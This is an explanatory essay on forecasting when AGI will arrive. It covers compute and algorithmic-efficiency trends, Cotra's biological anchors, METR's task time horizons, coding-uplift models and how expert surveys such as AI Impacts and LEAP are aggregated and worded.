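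She then needs to know which inputs have contributed to the trend and how fast they grew. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it about 1.3 million times. Hardware that improves at the pace of Moore's law would supply a factor of 32, and the remaining factor of about 40,000 would have to come mostly from spending. Multiplying even the $4.6 million that Davidson gave for the largest training run of 2020 by that factor gives nearly $200 billion, and today's runs already cost far more than $4.6 million. The trend in training computation therefore almost certainly has to slow before the end of 2036, unless hardware improves much faster than it has. Some inputs might partly replace others, as cheaper magnets did for accelerators, in which case the forecaster should estimate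 how much they can contribute.

Looking for limits can also mislead a forecaster. By 2006 Ayres had come to doubt that exponential economic growth would last. He listed seven drivers of past growth, including international trade, saving and cheap natural resources, and judged most of them nearly exhausted in rich countries. He thought growth in the United States might soon stop, but the American economy has grown much larger since. A limit on a known input is a good reason to lower the forecast, but a confident date for the end of a trend needs as much evidence as a confident date for an invention. The evidence that the accelerator trend would end was unusually strong, because one field's budget paid for nearly everything.

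Finally, people may have chosen the measure because it looked smooth. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which found fairly smooth algorithmic progress in areas such as chess and physics simulation. Grace advised readers to treat the results as optimistic, because problems that are advancing quickly attract attention and problems with good measures may advance faster than others. A forecaster who tries twenty measures and keeps the straightest line will also underestimate *K*, and her range will be too narrow. She can guard against this by checking whether the line fits results that came out after it was first published.

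A trend that passes these checks still forecasts only the quantity it measures. To get a date for AGI, the forecaster also has to decide what value of that quantity would be enough.

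## Getting from a trend to a date for advanced AI

To get a date for AGI from a trend, a forecaster must first decide how high the measured quantity has to rise. If the quantity doubles every *d* months and the threshold is *R* times today's level, the trend reaches the threshold in *d* × log₂(*R*) months. But nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows how much computation it takes or how it would score on a test. Forecasters have tried to estimate the threshold from the human brain, from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

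### Brain-based estimates of the computation needed

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her report measured progress by effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. She estimated how much effective compute AGI would need and how fast the amount available to developers was growing.

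To estimate the computation required, Cotra used several "biological anchors", or guesses based on the computation that produced human intelligence. For the most natural one, she started from the computation a human brain performs and estimated how much it would take to train an artificial network of similar capacity. That amount depends on how far ahead the system must plan, because a system that learns from month-long attempts needs more computation per lesson than one that gets feedback every second, so she calculated it for planning horizons of seconds, weeks and years. A much larger anchor was the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She combined the anchors, weighting each, then projected how spending would grow, hardware would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

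In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviewed which of the model's inputs had been wrong. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had compared Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model with data from Epoch AI. Davidson's update added AI's contribution to AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation. But effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they expected, mainly because algorithms improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

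Alexander estimates that the model had to cover about twelve powers of ten. The table shows how long that takes at different constant growth rates.

| Growth rates | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With only the computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| With only the algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
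| With both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the numbers for algorithms removes most of the error. When Crox put all of Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was the OpenAI image-recognition result that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI, 1.3-fold a year or a halving every 32 months, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test with a clear score but not at a system that does not exist. Without this adjustment, her figure would have been 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error and the image-recognition measurement for the rest. Alexander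 explains that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and this test was an easy one.

Cotra also used single values for some growth rates where she could have used ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this made the forecast too confident. The report gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive by the date many forecasters now give as their median.

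### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued that the brain's computation is enough to run the brain's algorithm, which nobody knows how to write. Forecasters can't infer from it how much computation an unknown algorithm would need, or when someone will find one. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky expected a change of method too large to count as "algorithmic progress", much as people could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900.

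Some defenders of the anchors replied that deep learning partly copies the brain, so the brain's computation is relevant to how much a similar system needs, and that Yudkowsky exaggerated how wasteful biology is. Alexander replies that progress since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better efficiency, as Cotra assumed. The only kink he sees in the trend came in 2024, when reasoning systems arrived, and he does not think this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

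This is a good defence of Cotra's account of the past six years, but it does not show that the same kind of system will reach AGI with the amount of computation she estimated. Her model treats every future invention as a reduction in the computation needed for training, so more computation can always make up for a missing idea. If AGI needs something that today's methods can't learn with any amount of computation, the model can't represent the delay.

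Yudkowsky concluded that AGI would come earlier than Cotra thought. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would find another method long before the 2050s. Alexander thinks this reasoning was sound and that the first possibility is coming true.

The choice of anchor has mattered less than people expected. When training computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the requirement moves the date by only about three years. The same error would move the date much further if growth slowed, and training computation probably can't keep growing at its present rate until 2036. The recalculated date of 2030 is weaker support for the model than it looks. It agrees with many forecasters' current views, but the threshold is untested because the predicted event has not happened.

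### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures what systems can do instead of the resources used to build them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. When it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the humans.

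METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1. The AI then succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes.

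A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

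The 2025 paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228.

| Models included in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original results for the oldest models |
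| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth, although the models were largely the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised them for newer models, which made the trend line steeper.

The latest models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Version 1.1 of the test has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on five of them.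 Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which is close to version 1.1's trend since 2023, but the 2025 paper reported seven months.

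### How far to trust the horizon

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum author ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their completion times suggest. This possible bias remains untested.

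In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models moved through that easier range after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes in version 1.1. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore reflect an easy part of the scale.

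METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check. The people whose completion times set each task's length are as new to the task as the AI is. METR says its two-hour tasks are best compared with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It expects horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable tasks.

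Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. At 80% success, METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because METR had not measured those models, so Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from a general index of AI ability. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast date by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling. The delay would be longer if the gap is growing, as Naam argues.

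### Which horizon would be enough

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would still have to judge what time horizon advanced AI requires. The AI Futures Project at first used METR's horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group later wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

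The table below starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes a working year is 2,000 hours and the next doubling takes 131 days. The columns differ in whether later doublings take less time.

| Horizon required | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Every doubling takes 131 days | Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
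| One working year | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| Three working years | April 2028 | April 2029 | December 2030 |
| 100 working years | November 2028 | February 2031 | February 2036 |

On the curve from the earlier example, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% takes two more doublings, or almost nine months at the steady rate.

The choice of threshold affects the date a great deal if growth slows down, but hardly at all if growth keeps speeding up. In the left-hand column, where growth speeds up, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 1,310 days, and the horizon exceeds every possible threshold by September 2029.

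The case for ever-faster growth in AI time horizons is that people have no obvious limit on the length of project they can complete, given time. An AI with all the same skills would have an unlimited horizon too, which steady doubling would never reach. The recent trend has also been faster than the long-run one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

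That pattern also fits growth that sped up once, in 2024, when reasoning systems appeared, and then continued steadily at the higher rate. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A few years of data can't show which pattern will continue. Thomas Kwa pointed out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this assumption alone could move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

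A forecaster who extends the horizon trend assumes that new inventions will keep arriving as they have since 2019, and that AGI needs no ability that METR's tasks leave out. The tasks do not test continual learning, for example. Humans and AI both start each task without background knowledge, so an AI could reach a very long horizon without being able to learn a job over several months.

### Extrapolating the speed-up of programmers

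These problems led the AI Futures Project to look for a quantity with a clearer threshold. Its forecasting model, launched in *AI Futures Model* (2025), originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

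An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the forecast extrapolates the excess, uplift − 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

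The table shows what happens when one or two inputs change.

| Inputs | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Both of these changes | 4.95 | 17 | January 2028 |
| Uplift of 1.2x in August 2026 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 4x in August 2026 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
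| Doubling every 12 months | 4.25 | 51 | November 2030 |

The alternative values for the starting uplift come from conflicting estimates. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x.

The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because a model well above Anthropic's usual trend had come out during the period. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the excess by a constant factor, the doubling time is still right, but if the exaggeration has grown, the doubling time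 is too short.

In the median case, the full model gives a threshold of 32x. The group chose 20x for the simple version because AI can do the same coding less efficiently than people. If the work AI automates took no time, an uplift of 2x would mean that AI does half the coding work, 20x would mean 95%, and 32x would mean about 97%.

This also shows a weakness of the method, since a company whose AI does 95% of the coding might still need its engineers if the last 5% is essential. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually masters every coding task. Its automation curve levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, a number Kwa called somewhat arbitrary. Using this curve means assuming that any invention needed for the last few tasks will arrive on schedule.

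The project also built a method based on AI companies' revenue, and found that the uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this mildly encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and each method extrapolates from the same few years of unusually fast progress. Their personal forecasts, which allow for what the model leaves out, differ much more than the methods' dates do.

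| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment before it was published.

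### A model that never reaches full automation

Kwa's simpler model shows how much of the result depends on such details. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. In this model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, getting close to 100% but never reaching it. People do the remaining tasks, which limit the overall speed of research.

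The main uncertainty is how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% of tasks requires between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes over four times as many powers of ten as that. At the growth rates he assumed for early 2026, fivefold a year from software and 2.6-fold from computation, getting from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also includes AI's effect on research and a later slowdown in the growth of computation, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

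Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress "hits a wall". He said progress would hit a wall if growth in computing and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find nothing new worth scaling up. His conclusion leaves open much of what a forecaster wants to know, because it sets aside the case where the missing inventions don't arrive, and the model gives no probability for that case. Kwa also warned that he had spent only about 15 hours on the model and had not thought much about the exact inputs.

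### From automated coding to AGI

A date for an Automated Coder is not a date for AGI, because writing code is only part of AI research, and AI research is only one occupation. METR (2026) gives a formula for how much faster coding would speed up AI research. Suppose coding takes up a share *β* of researchers' time and AI speeds up nothing else. Under the Cobb–Douglas model, which is common in economics, a coding uplift of *u* raises research output by a factor of *u*^*β*. If *β* is one half, an uplift of 20x makes researchers about 4.5 times as productive. The model assumes researchers can make up for scarce ideas by running more code. If they can't, the half of the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain to 1.9x.

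The work left after coding is largely judgment, where AI is weaker. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts two later milestones. One is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The other is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. LEAP's definition of AGI allows more failures than Top-Expert-Dominating AI does, but it also requires the system to be on sale and affordable.

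To estimate the chance of AGI, as LEAP defines it, by the end of 2036, a forecaster can combine a forecast for an Automated Coder with her own estimate of how soon AGI would follow. Halstead's August forecast gives an Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If she accepts those figures, she might then give AGI a 60% chance of following within two years and an 80% chance within seven. An Automated Coder that arrives before 2030 leaves at least seven years for AGI to follow, which contributes 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. One that arrives between 2030 and 2035 leaves at least two years, which adds 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. The total is 60%, plus a little for an Automated Coder that arrives later or AGI that arrives by a different route.

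The 60% and 80% for the second step are invented, not derived from any trend. If she halves both because she thinks AI will still lack continual learning after mastering coding, her answer falls to 30%.

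## Asking experts

Trends alone can't give a forecaster a date for AGI. She also has to judge how soon AGI would follow an Automated Coder, and people who work on the unsolved problems may judge that better than she can. But surveys of them are easy to misread, because small changes in a question can move the resulting date by decades.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, so they don't have to decide for themselves who is an expert. The first two rounds covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on the 2023 round, which added three more conferences and a journal. The organisers had working e-mail addresses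 for 18,459 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) replied. Response rates in the earlier rounds were slightly higher.

The main question asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption, and they ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They estimate when such machines would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt them. This is a higher standard than LEAP's AGI because it includes physical work and allows no other exceptions.

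A smaller, randomly chosen group instead estimates when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast for each question reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months before the 2023 round, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The added venues don't explain the change, since researchers from the original two gave very similar answers. But the dates for 32 narrower tasks, which are steps towards that goal, moved only one year earlier on average, so the 13-year shift may partly reflect a change of mood.

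AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were well over a year old by then, so even the newest round can't show how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

### How thousands of answers become one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date of 2047 is the year when this average curve crosses 50%.

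The mean is sensitive to people with extreme views. The table shows invented answers from five researchers.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 0% | 2% | 10% | 30% | 80% | 24% | 10% |
| Chance by 2080 | 10% | 70% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 74% | 90% |

One optimist pulls the mean for 2036 far above the median, while one sceptic pulls the mean for 2080 below the median. A curve based on means therefore starts rising earlier and takes longer to approach 100% than one based on medians.

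Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the 2023 survey data to test how much the choice of curve matters. He found that the gamma curve often fits badly, because it can match only two of a respondent's three points exactly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, the combined forecast hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

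The choice between mean and median had a large effect, and so did the choice of question. Adamczewski's own version uses the median and gives equal weight to the answers about tasks and occupations.

| Questions included | Combined by | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

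The 2110 figure for occupations comes from his recalculation; the published figure is 2116. He chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, but he had very little confidence that it is better than the mean. He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, but then a single answer of 0% can pull the whole forecast to zero.

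He was much more confident that reports should show how widely experts disagree, which a median year alone does not show. In his combined version, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

Drawing a straight line between two points on the original curve for tasks, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, gives a chance of about 29% by the end of 2036. The curve also gave a 10% chance by 2027, and nearly all of that time has now passed without the event. Ruling out the roughly 9% assigned to the time already passed lowers the chance by the end of 2036 to about 22%. Adamczewski's combined curve gives well under 20%.

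### How wording moves the answer

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two questions are 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

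Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties. The occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics, the category that includes respondents' own.

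Respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to ignore adoption and think only about feasibility. Even specialists can read the question as including adoption. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the date for occupations as requiring "economic deployment".

Answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a number of years or a probability. Half the respondents saw a probability and supplied a number of years, while the others saw a number of years and supplied a probability. The table shows the median answers in 2023, from Adamczewski's summary of the raw data.

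| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for the year when there would be a 50% chance that machines could beat humans at every task gave a date 20 years away. Those asked for a probability put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. AI Impacts found the same pattern in earlier rounds of the survey. It doesn't know which wording gets more accurate answers, so it gives them equal weight.

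Researchers answered about 13 years before the end of 2036. Drawing straight lines between their median answers gives a chance by then of 31% for tasks when they gave years and 16% when they gave probabilities. For occupations, when they gave probabilities, the chance is below 1% using the median and 8% using the mean. A single survey taken in one month can therefore support almost any figure from 1% to 31%.

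This leaves writers free to quote whichever result they prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for full automation, six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations.

Anyone running a survey should therefore use several wordings, assign them at random and publish all the results. Testing the questions first also helps. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its staff listened to test respondents think aloud as they took the survey, which revealed how they interpreted the questions.

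### LEAP's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute instead runs a monthly survey of LEAP, the panel whose definition of AGI is used for the 2036 event. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The institute also surveys members of the public for comparison and collects panelists' written reasons for their forecasts.

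LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes of opinion can be separated from changes in who responds. In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Respondents used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, average ratings rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

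In the same wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The later figures assume that AGI arrives this century, so multiplying them by 80%, the probability that it does, gives the overall chance of AGI: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore around 2057, not 2050.

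To get a figure for the end of 2036, we can assume a constant hazard rate from the survey until the end of 2039. That is about 13.7 years, of which 10.7 fall before the end of 2036. The chance is

1 − 0.8^(10.7/13.7) ≈ 16%.

The 16% figure is approximate. It would be about 13% if panelists think the hazard starts near zero and rises steadily. Also, the product of two median answers may differ from the median of the panelists' individual products. Still, 16% is a reasonable reading of the experts' view, well above the base rate of about 4% and well below the 30% to 60% from the trend-based calculation.

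The 2023 survey oddly gives a higher figure, 22%, for a harder event. One reason may be that LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and the panel has to recognise it, which could take years. Another is that the 22% comes from means, while LEAP reports medians. When respondents supplied probabilities in 2023, the median answers gave 16%, so the two groups may disagree less than their headline dates suggest.

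### Predicting what other panelists will say

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute. In 2025 the institute described scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario had come closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

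The institute's report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the press repeated it. Gizmodo wrote in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* that experts gave the scenario "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

However, an expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will. Both expect a 23% share, but the first panelist sees no chance that a majority will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance.

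Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the mistake. The institute then corrected its report and its forum post, as comments under *Introducing LEAP* record. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best.

The AGI question avoids this problem because it concerns the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. That is a definite event, so 80% is a real probability. The institute reasonably uses the panel as judge, because no measurement could settle whether AI outperforms professionals in every office job. But respondents have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 and five more years of argument about it should answer 2040.

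Researchers may be poor at this kind of prediction. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 44% of those asked thought they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when machines would beat humans at every task, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. Yet respondents' estimates of the chance of machines doing so within 20 years ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th.

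### Who answers, and how carefully

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15%, so the people who replied could differ from those who didn't. One commenter suspected that researchers unworried about AI's risks had never opened the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and by paying respondents $50 after payment substantially raised the response rate in a trial. About 95% of people who answered one question continued to the end, so few can have quit because they disapproved of the questions. AI Impacts also points out that a similar-sized survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

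The known biases in who replied look modest. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did expected machines to beat humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents expected. If everyone had replied, the combined date would probably have been slightly earlier.

Forecasts depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

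Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies.

Staff at AI companies see models before the public does, which is a reason to trust their forecasts. But their careers, and often their money, depend on AI advancing quickly, and people who expected fast progress were more likely to take these jobs. Academics, in turn, have an interest in believing that AI needs new ideas, because that makes their work more important. A survey can't separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest on forecasts, but it can report results for each group, so that readers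 can see how much the overall result depends on the mix of respondents.

Being an expert in AI also doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues warn. But lack of forecasting practice probably doesn't explain the late dates, because LEAP's superforecasters have plenty of practice and their median year was only three years earlier than the experts'. The comparison is weakened by the possibility that superforecasters who know little about AI adopt the experts' opinions.

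Most respondents also give the matter little thought. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes and covers other topics besides the date of human-level AI. Thomas Kwa spent about 60 times as long on even a quickly built model. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Averaging can improve on individual answers only if their errors differ, and hurried people may well make the same errors.

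### What experts know that trends leave out

Even so, experts can consider obstacles that no benchmark measures. A researcher who has spent years trying to make models learn continually knows which methods have failed and whether the failures are becoming more informative. The trend in METR's time horizons doesn't include this knowledge. Someone who works in a hospital or a law firm may also know why a system that passes every exam still couldn't do the job. One LEAP panelist quoted by Gizmodo said that every job looks easy to people who don't do it, and expected "unexpected barriers" to delay the benefits of even very fast progress.

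It is less clear that this knowledge explains the late dates. Three-quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI, which suggests that they had missing ideas in mind. But AI Impacts also asked respondents to its 2023 survey how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of each input. On average, they thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed AI the most, and that less progress in algorithms or less effort by researchers would have slowed it the least. This fits poorly with the idea that progress depends mainly on inventions. However, many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, so they may have misunderstood the question.

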